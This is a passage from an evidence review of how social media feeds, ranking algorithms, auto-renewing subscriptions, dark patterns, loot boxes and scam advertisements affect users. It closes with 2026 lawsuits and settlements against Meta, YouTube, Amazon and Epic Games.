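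The student experiment reveals a limitation of all these trials, which is that participants quit alone while their friends stayed. If being left out makes people anxious, that anxiety offsets some of the benefit of leaving, and the trials understate how much better people would feel if everyone left. But the trials may also miss some of the benefit of a platform that helps people keep in touch, because friendships take longer than six weeks to fade. Policies that affect a whole group provide a better comparison. Allcott and colleagues mention a growing number of studies in which school phone restrictions improved pupils' wellbeing, their marks or both.

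### Adolescents

The deactivation trials enrolled nobody under 18, although much of the public argument is about teenagers. Researchers who study teenagers rely mainly on surveys that compare heavy users with light users, and they disagree sharply about what the surveys show.

*A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026), by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, argues that time on social media has "basically zero" power to predict young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents two large studies of young people as further evidence that the alarm is unjustified. In contrast, After Babel's *The Many Lines of Evidence That Social Media is Not Safe* cites a 2026 review by Teague and colleagues, the largest review yet of studies that follow young people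 over time. It linked social media use to later depression, self-injurious thoughts, substance use and lower marks. The After Babel writers campaign on the issue, and Ferguson has long opposed what he regards as panics about media.

After Babel also cites a 2022 review in which each extra hour of social media a day was associated with 13% higher odds of depressive symptoms. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. For a teenager with a 10% chance of symptoms, one more hour a day would be associated with a chance of about 11.2%, and three more hours with about 13.8%. A parent might not notice the first difference, but if the hours were the cause, three more a day would add about 38,000 cases among a million such teenagers.

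Surveys that link social media use to unhappiness cannot establish that one causes the other. A lonely teenager may turn to her phone because she is lonely, which would produce the same correlation even if the phone did her no harm. Statistical controls deal with some of this problem, but they can also hide real damage. If late-night scrolling ruins a boy's schoolwork and his trouble at school makes him depressed, a researcher who controls for school life removes part of the harm she set out to measure. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual survey methods to their own data from the election trial, the answers differed from the experimental result in directions they could not have predicted. This is reason for caution both for people who think social media is harmful and for people who doubt it. The small average correlations are therefore good reason to doubt that social media makes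 most teenagers much unhappier, but they do not show that it harms none of them.

### What ranking adds

Social media may harm people even without ranking posts. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used the gradual spread of Facebook through American colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. To measure the effect of ranking itself, researchers have to change the order of posts while keeping the platform the same.

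*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

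Tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 SD). They left readers angrier (by 0.27 SD), though also slightly happier (by 0.12 SD). The researchers also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like these, which the ranking formula did not consider. Users liked the algorithm's choices marginally better overall (by 0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. For political posts, the company's measure of success therefore conflicted with its users' wishes, which is the gap between *E* and *V* that a proxy objective can produce.

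When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell because the tweets users removed came mostly from the other side. Users kept about as many attacks on their opponents as before but lost those on their own side. A feed that follows people's stated wishes may therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

The audit covers a single moment, and reading 20 tweets for a survey is not much like an evening of scrolling. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed what 1,256 participants saw on X over a week in the summer of 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed as it loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party and support for undemocratic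 practices. For some participants, the extension moved posts with at least four of these attitudes far down the feed. For others, it inserted extra posts of this kind at random points.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift with about three years of change in American public opinion, but the margins of error extend almost to zero, and they did not test whether the shifts lasted. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger, by 5 points out of 100, and less sadness, by almost 4. These differences in mood had disappeared by the end of the week. Changing the feed made no measurable difference to how long people spent on X or how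 often they liked and shared posts, so a company might be able to rank hostile posts lower at little cost.

This experiment shows how changing the order of posts can affect people, but not how much harm X's own ranking does, because the researchers chose which posts to move.

Several experiments have compared a platform's real ranking with none. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues note that, in results published in 2023, the change had no significant effect on hostility between parties when the researchers measured it between two weeks and three months later. This is the best evidence against the view that ranking drives political division. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) points out that ranking strongly influenced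 which political posts people saw and responded to. The null result is therefore not due to a change too slight to notice.

A later experiment on X offers one explanation for it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Their sample was 4,965 active American users, according to Nature Asia. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and more conservative on some current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way hardly changed.

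The difference seems to arise because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking stopped. If Facebook's feed works similarly, turning it off in 2020 came too late to undo its effects. This is a conjecture, because the two companies rank posts differently and X had a new owner by 2023. The experiment also found no effect on which party people supported. A change of opinion doesn't necessarily harm the person who changes it, and it matters more to Tufekci's fear about who can influence the public than to the claim that feeds make their users unhappy.

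The closest test of that claim is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment in which 9,386 adults used either a platform's normal ranking or one of five alternatives. The alternatives reduced polarization and also affected how many good experiences users reported and how much time they spent. Mental health, one of ten main outcomes the researchers had named in advance, did not change by a statistically significant amount. Unless longer trials find otherwise, the evidence that ranking itself harms mental health is weak, though the evidence that it selects angrier posts is fairly strong.

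### YouTube and extremism

Tufekci's best-known example was YouTube, which she suspected of leading viewers towards increasingly extreme videos. Later research gives this little support. Milli and colleagues summarise several audits that found people often reached extremist channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. On this account, most viewers of extreme videos were already looking for them, and the recommendations did not convert casual viewers.

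These findings rule out the claim that YouTube leads everyone who starts with a campaign rally to white supremacist videos. They don't show that Tufekci was wrong about what she saw, since one person's recommendations can differ greatly from the average and YouTube has changed its system over the years. Ranking may also influence which channels people subscribe to, as it did on X, where the ranked feed changed which accounts people chose to follow. If YouTube's recommendations sometimes prompt a subscription, an audit that starts from subscriptions will attribute some of the algorithm's influence to the viewer's choice. Nobody has yet run an experiment on YouTube like the one on X to find out how often this happens.

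### Serious harm behind a small average

An average effect of 0.06 SD could mean that a platform makes every user slightly less happy. It could also mean that 95% of users feel no effect and the other 5% lose 1.2 SD each (0.05 × 1.2 = 0.06), enough to take someone from the middle of the population to roughly the bottom eighth. The average loss would also be 0.06 SD if 10% of users lost 1 SD, another 10% gained 0.4 SD, perhaps because they were isolated and found friends online, and the rest felt no effect.

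There is a hint of such differences in the election trial. Among women aged 18 to 24, quitting Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 SD, more than twice the effect in any other group by age and sex. The effect is still modest, and chance may partly explain the difference because Allcott and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance. They also found no significant difference for heavy users or for people who were already unhappy, two groups one might expect to suffer most. A minority of users may be badly harmed, but these data are not enough to identify them.

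Researchers could look for a small group of severely affected users by comparing the full distribution of scores instead of the averages. If quitting relieves severe distress in a few people, the worst scores should become rarer among those who quit, even when the average hardly moves. To identify these people, a trial would have to take each person off a platform and put them back on several times, in random order, and check whether their mood changes with each switch. A single change proves little about one person, because moods vary for many reasons.

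Trials need far more people to detect effects on rare events. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a feed raised the number of users who need hospital treatment for self-harm each year from 10 in 10,000 to 12. In a year-long trial with 10,000 people in each group, we would expect about 12 cases among those using the feed and 10 among the others, a gap that chance alone often produces. No trial so far could have detected such an increase, which would mean about 50,000 more cases a year among America's 254 million social media users.

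Platforms can test whether their feeds harm users, because they routinely test new features on very large numbers of people. A company could randomly assign autoplay, late-night notifications or ranking, one at a time, and ask users beforehand whether they want the feature. With consent and proper privacy protection, independent researchers could then link the results to surveys and health records, and follow people for years instead of weeks. Trials that include teenagers would need their parents' agreement, and would work best if whole schools or groups of friends changed together.

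## How do digital products take money that users did not mean to spend?

Payments leave records, so researchers can measure unwanted spending more precisely than unwanted scrolling. Much of this spending does not depend on AI. A company can earn a lot from forgotten subscriptions or confusing buttons without predicting anything about its customers, although prediction matters far more in fraud.

### Subscriptions that renew by default

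A typical offer is a free or cheap trial that turns into a full-price subscription unless the customer cancels. The customer enters a card number, uses the service for a while, and then may notice only a monthly charge on a bank statement. Cancelling takes effort, so people who forget, or who dread ringing a call centre, keep paying.

An example with invented figures shows what forgetting is worth. Suppose a service costs $10 a month and people want it for ten months on average. If everyone cancelled before the first unwanted bill, the average customer would pay $100. Now suppose that customers who have stopped wanting the service have only a 20% chance of remembering to cancel before each bill. If *q* is that chance, then on average:

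*unwanted payments per customer = (1 − q) / q*

This gives 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 unwanted payments. The average customer pays $140, so forgetting has raised revenue by 40%. If people wanted the service for only four months, the same forgetfulness would add $40 to the $40 they meant to spend, doubling revenue. Forgetting therefore raises revenue by a larger percentage for services that people tire of quickly.

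To measure this in real life, researchers need to know what customers would do if they had to choose. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses replacement bank cards to find out. When a card expires or goes missing, the customer usually has to give the subscription service new details, or the subscription lapses. The paper follows ten popular, unnamed services using records from a large American card network between 2017 and 2021. In an ordinary month, a service lost about 2% of its original subscribers. In the two months around a card replacement, it lost about 8% a month.

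They then fitted a model in which customers' liking for a service changes over time and customers only sometimes think about whether to keep it. They estimated that customers had, on average, an 18% chance of making an active decision in a given month, or about one decision every five or six months. Revenue was 87% higher on average than it would have been with fully attentive customers. The increase ranged from 14% at one service to 230% at another, where the average customer stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9. The average increase was 120% in a second model, which assumes that customers remember the subscription but find it a nuisance to cancel. The card records fit both explanations, though Einav and his colleagues think forgetting probably matters more.

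These estimates cover only people who had already subscribed, so they miss anyone who saw the renewal terms and stayed away. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) tested for this effect in an experiment with 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a European newspaper in 2018. Some readers got a trial offer that would renew at full price unless they cancelled. Others got a trial that ended by itself. Automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who subscribed during the trial period by 35%, and the number who subscribed at any time up to 20 months after it by 23%.

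Readers who accepted automatic renewal behaved much as the card study would predict. Those who no longer wanted the newspaper had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel, and they barely used the website. But Miller and his co-authors estimate that between 83% and 92% of readers prone to such inertia knew they were. Many avoided unwanted renewals by refusing the offer. Readers who did not foresee their inertia were up to five times as common among those who accepted as among readers in general.

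Automatic renewal therefore earned the newspaper much less than it would seem from its subscriber records. In the invented example, losing 23% of customers would reduce the gain in revenue from 40% to about 8% (0.77 × 1.40 ≈ 1.08). In the experiment, automatic renewal brought in about 2.5 cents more per reader, and by the sixteenth month chance could explain the difference. A company that looked only at people who took the trial would not notice how small the gain was, because among them automatic renewal seemed to raise the rate at which they became paying subscribers by 1,200%.

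The newspaper's high price, €34.99 a month after the introductory prices ended, may have made readers unusually careful. People may be less careful with a $3 app.

The length of a trial could also affect how often people forget to cancel. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025) sets out a theory in which companies choose the length mainly for its effect on customers' attention. In the newspaper experiment, four-week trials kept people subscribed slightly longer than two-week trials, but Miller and colleagues think this was because a few readers discovered they liked the newspaper.

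None of this requires AI, but a company could use prediction to decide who gets which offer. Tufekci worried about software that would find people when they are easiest to exploit. Miller and his colleagues tried a mild version of this. They used newspaper readers' earlier browsing to predict who would fail to foresee their own inertia, then simulated which offer would earn the most from each reader. The predictions were only weakly useful, but a newspaper knows much less about its readers than Facebook knows about its users, so larger platforms might predict better.

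### Dark patterns

A dark pattern is a design that steers users into choices they did not intend. A shop might advertise a discount that ends in ten minutes, then restart the clock when the customer reloads the page. It might add a fee on the last screen of the checkout, or word the button for refusing an offer so that customers feel foolish pressing it. These designs exploit people's ordinary tendencies to stick with the default, to want things that seem scarce, and to finish a purchase once they have spent time on it.

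Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, built software that visited about 11,000 popular English-language shopping sites, put products in the basket and went to the checkout. The software grouped similar pieces of text from about 53,000 product pages, and the researchers searched the groups for dark patterns. They found 1,818, on about 11% of the sites, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. On 183 sites, the messages were deceptive, like the discount clock that restarts.

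The true numbers were probably higher, because the software analysed only text and would have missed visual tricks such as a pale grey refusal button. The researchers also found 22 companies that supplied shops with ready-made dark patterns, two of which openly advertised features for deceptive messages. A small shop can therefore install a misleading message without designing one or training a model.

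The crawl shows how common these designs were in 2019 but not how much money they took. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested whether they change what people buy. American adults were offered an identity-theft protection service of doubtful value and randomly assigned to one of three versions of the offer. The first group could accept or decline. The second saw a mild dark pattern, in which the alternative to accepting was a button for "other options". The third saw an aggressive version, which also made them go through screens of information before they could refuse. Compared with the first group, the mild version more than doubled the share who signed up, and the aggressive version roughly quadrupled it. Participants believed they were spending their own money, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*, but the researchers never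 charged them.

The aggressive screens angered many people and the mild ones did not, so a company that wants to keep its customers has reason to prefer the mild ones. In a second experiment, hiding information, asking trick questions and making refusal difficult all worked well. Messages urging people to act at once did not increase sign-ups, so some countdown clocks on shopping sites may achieve very little. When the screens contained dark patterns, the price did not affect how many people accepted.

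Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that people with less education were more susceptible to the mild version. Other researchers have found no link between education and how well people spot dark patterns, but a person can recognise a trick and still give in to it, especially by the fifth screen. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, has sued Amazon over designs that signed people up for Prime and made it hard to cancel.

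### Purchases in games

Many games are free to download and earn money from purchases during play. Players often buy a currency that exists only in the game, which makes real prices harder to track. Some purchases are mistakes, as in the Federal Trade Commission's case against Epic Games over buttons in *Fortnite* that charged players unexpectedly. Other purchases are loot boxes, which contain random rewards, so players know the price but not what they will get.

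A game needs only a random-number generator to make the cost of a particular item hard to judge. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 1% chance of containing the costume that a player wants. On average, a player will need to buy 100 boxes, for $200, to get it. But after 100 boxes, about 37% of players will still not have it (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Each new box has the same 1% chance, however much the player has already spent.

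Close and colleagues' secondary analysis of survey data found that the top 5% of loot-box buyers generated about half of the revenue, which means they spent, on average, about 19 times as much as other buyers. These figures are rough because they rely on what players said they spent. *Loot box engagement*, a research review, also notes that people with gambling problems were over-represented in the data.

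Researchers have repeatedly found that people who spend more on loot boxes have more severe gambling problems, but the strength of the link varies widely. In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*, a large survey, whether someone was a problem gambler or had no gambling problem accounted for 37.7% of the variation in loot-box spending. Participants had chosen to join that survey knowing what it was about. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2019) surveyed 1,172 gamers who did not know the survey's purpose or that it was about loot boxes, and found that the link accounted for about 5% of the variation. The two percentages come from different comparisons, but the second survey is the better guide to ordinary players. *Adolescents and loot boxes* reports a link of about 12% among older teenagers, and those who had bought loot boxes in the past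 month scored more than twice as high for problem gambling as those who had not.

Researchers disagree about why loot box spending and problem gambling are linked. Loot boxes may introduce players to gambling, or people who already gamble uncontrollably may spend uncontrollably on loot boxes too. An impulsive temperament could also lead to both. All the studies in the review questioned people at a single point in time, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would need to follow players from before their first purchase.

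If loot boxes create gambling problems, there is a strong case for keeping them away from children, but if they attract people who already have gambling problems, spending limits would do more good. Either way, game companies take money from people who have trouble controlling their spending, which is the main concern about money extraction.

### Scam advertisements

AI plays its largest role in fraud. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Horwitz's November 2025 Reuters report on internal Meta documents. According to the documents, Meta projected late in 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which showed clear signs of fraud, and that it earned about $7 billion a year from them.

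Meta said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements, but the company declined to give a corrected figure. Meta also said that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that it had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025.

The $16 billion includes revenue from ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products, whose customers may have received what they paid for, so it doesn't measure what victims lost. The $7 billion is more closely tied to fraud, but it is what scammers paid Meta, not what they took from people. Victims probably lost more than that, because scammers are unlikely to keep buying ads that cost more than they bring in.

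The software that chooses advertisements makes the problem worse without anyone intending it. Meta shows people advertisements they seem likely to respond to, so somebody who clicks on a scam is likely to see more scams. Likelihood of response is a proxy objective, and it is especially harmful here because the people who respond most readily to fraud are the ones who most need protection from it.

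According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Among 100 advertisers that each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, about 90 would be frauds, and all 100 could stay. A lower threshold would ban more fraudulent advertisers but also more honest businesses.

Meta charged these advertisers more to win its auctions instead of banning them. Suppose an honest shop's advertisement is worth $0.04 in the auction and Meta adds a $0.02 penalty for a suspected scammer. The scammer must now pay about $0.06 to win. A scammer who expects to make $0.05 from the advertisement will drop out, but one who expects to make $0.10 will pay the penalty. The policy reduces the number of scams, but the remaining ones make the most money per viewer. Meta said its tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, which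 is some evidence that the policy was not simply a way to profit from fraud.

Other documents suggest that revenue limited what Meta was willing to do about scam advertisements. In early 2025, the team that vetted advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, although Meta says this was not a hard limit. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion, while the scam advertisements with the most legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months.

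In the second half of 2024, a special team at Meta cut the share of its revenue from Chinese advertisers that came from scams and other banned content from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta said the team had always been temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to step up their efforts worldwide. Even so, the fall to 9% shows that Meta could remove much of this advertising when it tried.

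Scammers also use AI. Consultants whom Meta hired to study the Chinese market found that advertisers used it to generate fake documents in case Meta checked their identity. When Horwitz bought test advertisements promising a return of 10% a week, Meta offered to improve them with AI. More than 20,000 people saw the advertisements before the test ended. These examples show that AI can help scammers, but not how much of the money they take is due to AI.

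### Prices set from personal data

A shop that knows its customers well can charge each a different price. Suppose one customer would pay up to $12 for a product and another up to $8. A shop with a single price earns the most by charging $8 and selling to both, for a total of $16. If it can tell them apart, it can charge $12 and $8, for a total of $20, and the first customer pays $4 more. But if the second customer would pay only $5, a shop with a single price would charge $12 and sell only to the first. Personal pricing would then let the second customer buy too, without raising the price for the first.

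In a field experiment for *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Dubé and Misra used machine learning to set prices for the business customers of ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site. They estimated that personalized prices would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. Customers were worse off as a group, but more than 60% of them got a lower price.

There is less evidence about ordinary shoppers. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff reported that pricing firms could use details such as a person's location and browsing history to set individual prices. Their examples were hypothetical, so the report is better evidence of what these firms can do than of how much anyone has overpaid.

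Personal pricing also fits the definition of money extraction less clearly than a scam does, because the customer sees the price and chooses to accept it. But the customer usually does not know that the shop offered someone else a lower price, and might wait or buy elsewhere if they knew.

### Does spending reveal what people want?

Many economists infer what people value from what they pay for. On this view, somebody who keeps paying for a subscription must want it, and critics who say otherwise are substituting their own taste. The newspaper experiment is the best evidence for this objection, because most readers who tended to forget knew this about themselves and turned down the offer. Automatic renewal is also convenient for people who want a service, and at one of the ten services in the card study, inattention added only 14% to revenue.

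But a payment is weak evidence that someone wants to pay. In the same experiment, readers who stayed after an automatic renewal hardly opened the newspaper. In *Discussion*, his slides on the card study, Strulov-Shlain observes that many long-standing subscribers would not sign up again if their subscription suddenly ended. He adds that how bad this is depends on why they stay. Someone who puts off a tedious phone call that would save $10 may be choosing sensibly, although the company decided how tedious the call would be.

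Dark patterns are harder to defend in this way. When the screen used dark patterns, a higher price made no difference to how many people accepted identity-theft protection. If they had been buying it because they valued it, fewer should have accepted at the higher price. The defense fails altogether for fraud, because victims pay for something that does not exist.

Loot boxes are the hardest case because payments don't show whether a player wants to keep spending. A player who spends $100 a month on them may be enjoying an expensive hobby or may wish every month that she could stop. Game companies could find out by offering a monthly spending limit that players cannot lift on the day they reach it, much as Allcott and colleagues did with screen time. If the heaviest spenders chose low limits and kept them, that would be good evidence that they had been spending more than they wanted.

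## What have courts and regulators established about these designs?

By early November 2026, only one American jury had found that a social media platform's design injured a particular user. The amounts companies have paid are a poor guide to what anyone has proved about these designs. Most of the other large cases ended in settlements, in which the company pays without a court ruling on the accusations, and the year's largest penalty concerned privacy.

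### The K.G.M. verdict

A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap over compulsive use that began in childhood. She testified that she started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and had depression and self-harm tendencies by ten, according to The Hans India's *Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case*. By 13 she had been diagnosed with social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations rather than any particular post.

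On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found, by ten votes to two, that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had not warned users adequately, and that their designs were a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. California requires nine of 12 jurors to agree in a civil case, and they only have to think negligence more likely than not.

The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was liable for $4.2 million (70%) and Google, which owns YouTube, for $1.8 million (30%), according to DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement*. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than for compensation. "Malice" includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the jurors did not have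 to find that anyone at either company meant to harm K.G.M.

A "substantial factor" contributed to the harm but need not be the only or main cause. The verdict also does not establish how much autoplay, infinite scroll or ranking each contributed.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in early June. Both then appealed, Meta first and YouTube on 13 July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). YouTube says it is a video streaming service, not social media. Both companies also argued at trial that the case encroached on Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Appeal courts seldom reweigh evidence, so the companies probably have a better chance of overturning the verdict on Section 230 than by disputing the facts of K.G.M.'s childhood.

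Her case was the first of more than 1,600 similar lawsuits to reach trial. If every plaintiff won $6 million, the companies would owe about $9.6 billion, but the plaintiffs' histories differ, and many would lose or settle for less.

A second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers, S.J., aged 16, and K.D.B., aged 18. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. days before the trial and with K.D.B. after jury selection began, which left Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. Snap then settled with both teenagers, and their lawyers announced the deal on 2 November, during jury selection, as CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports. The trial would have been Snap's first in this litigation, and its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, was on the list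 of expected witnesses.

Two other teenagers whose cases came up after K.G.M.'s had already settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district due for trial settled with all the companies. The companies may be settling the cases they are most likely to lose, or they may just want to avoid more weeks of testimony about their internal affairs. Because these cases ended early, nobody knows how often other juries would agree with K.G.M.'s jury.

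### Meta's settlement with the states

Twenty-nine states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, misled the public about the harm, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. In opening arguments, California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm. Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories.

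Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). This makes Meta's promises enforceable in court. National Law Review's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* reports that she called the agreement fair and reasonable, but that assessment did not address the accusations, which Meta still denies. The jury had heard Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testify that the company designed its software to encourage use even if this damaged a user's mental health, but it never had to decide whether he was right.

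Meta had reason to settle even if it expected to win. It had warned that losing could expose it to more than $1 trillion in penalties, according to San Jose Inside's *Meta Agrees To Pay Nearly $17B in Settlement with States*. A 2% chance of losing $1 trillion is an expected loss of $20 billion, more than the nearly $17 billion Meta agreed to pay.

Accounts of how much Meta will pay differ because they count different things. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026) gives a guaranteed minimum of $12.2 billion and a maximum of $17.1 billion, which many reports round to $17 billion. Texas made its own deal for over $1 billion, which brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta's figure is also "up to $18 billion". Scientific American explains that Meta will certainly pay $12.7 billion of this, and will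 pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar restrictions and match that sum.

San Jose Inside gives a lower maximum of $16.68 billion. The states also settled claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data, for more than $460 million. Adding that to $16.68 billion gives about $17.1 billion, which may explain the difference. However, CyberInsider treats the $460 million as additional to the $17.1 billion.

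Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years. That averages at most $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Changes to its products may cost it more than the payments if they reduce the time teenagers spend looking at advertisements.

Meta has six months to make those changes for users under 18. It must limit them to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined, and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Minnesota calls the daily limit a "hard cap", but a parent can lift both restrictions, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Both restrictions last five years. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the limit will fall to an hour a day on each platform, the block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and both will last ten years.

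Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 15 minutes of continuous use, mute notifications during school hours, hide like counts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must check ages more thoroughly and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

These restrictions are much stronger than the voluntary limits that Allcott and his colleagues offered adults, because they apply unless a parent intervenes. But according to PBS, autoplay and ranking stay on by default, and teenagers must choose to turn autoplay off or see posts in chronological order. Many will probably leave the settings alone, so the settlement may do more to cap the time they spend than to change how the feed holds their attention. They may also move to other apps, as adults who quit Instagram did, which is a reason to apply the same rules to rival platforms.

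An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and will publish summaries of its findings. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), only the participating governments and the courts can enforce the agreement, so a parent cannot sue Meta for breaking it. Individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims. A critic interviewed by PBS objected that the agreement set no targets for finding children under 13 who are already on the platforms.

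### New Mexico's two cases

New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. New Mexico won two cases against Meta on its own, one about children's safety and the other about privacy.

In the safety case, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million on 24 March 2026, the day before the K.G.M. verdict. Later orders brought the state's judgments to more than $900 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* puts the total at $942 million and reports that the court also ordered Meta to make its platform safer. The state had sued over sexual exploitation of young people as well as harm to their mental health, so the whole sum cannot be counted as a penalty for designs that extract attention. Meta is challenging these judgments too.

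The $25 billion penalty came in the privacy case, which New Mexico filed in 2021. A personality quiz on Facebook had harvested data from about 87 million profiles, and its makers sold the data to Cambridge Analytica, whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In September 2026, jurors found Meta liable for more than 43 million violations of consumer protection law because it had made misleading statements about how it handled personal data. Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty in October and wrote that the deception was intentional, according to the Associated Press.

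The penalty comes to about $580 per violation, out of a maximum of $5,000. That is about $12,000 and roughly 20 violations per New Mexico resident, so the 43 million violations are not a count of people harmed. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta's lawyers proposed no more than $3.4 billion and said a much larger award would be unconstitutional. Meta says it will appeal.

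Jurors also rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content. The case is strong evidence that Facebook misled people about their data, which supports part of Tufekci's complaint about companies that capture data to persuade people. It does not establish that the feed is addictive.

### Amazon and Epic Games

In June 2023, the Federal Trade Commission filed a complaint alleging that Amazon had signed up millions of people for Prime, its paid membership, without their proper consent. The complaint also said that Amazon called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war, and that cancelling involved four pages, six clicks and 15 options.

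In September 2025, shortly before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms of Prime. The other claims, including those about cancellation, went to trial, and Amazon settled within days for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, which is about $43 each, or nearly three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. Amazon also had to offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel it.

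The Federal Trade Commission alleged that confusing buttons in *Fortnite* charged players when they tried to wake the game from sleep mode or preview an item. It also accused Epic Games, the game's maker, of letting children buy in-game currency without their parents' consent and of locking the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Epic agreed in December 2022 to pay $245 million for refunds, so no judge or jury ruled on these allegations. The commission had sent players nearly $200 million by the middle of 2025. Epic agreed to pay another $275 million over children's privacy, which is why some reports give a total of $520 million.

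Neither case depended on proof of psychological injury. A company can refund an unwanted charge, but a court compensating someone for years of unwanted scrolling has to decide what that time was worth.

### Regulation in Europe and Australia

European Union regulators can act on addictive design before anyone proves an injury in court, because the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users' wellbeing. In February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken this law through infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It said that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its screen-time warnings. The Commission suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time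 and change how it recommends videos.

TikTok called this account false. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can answer it before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission rules against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

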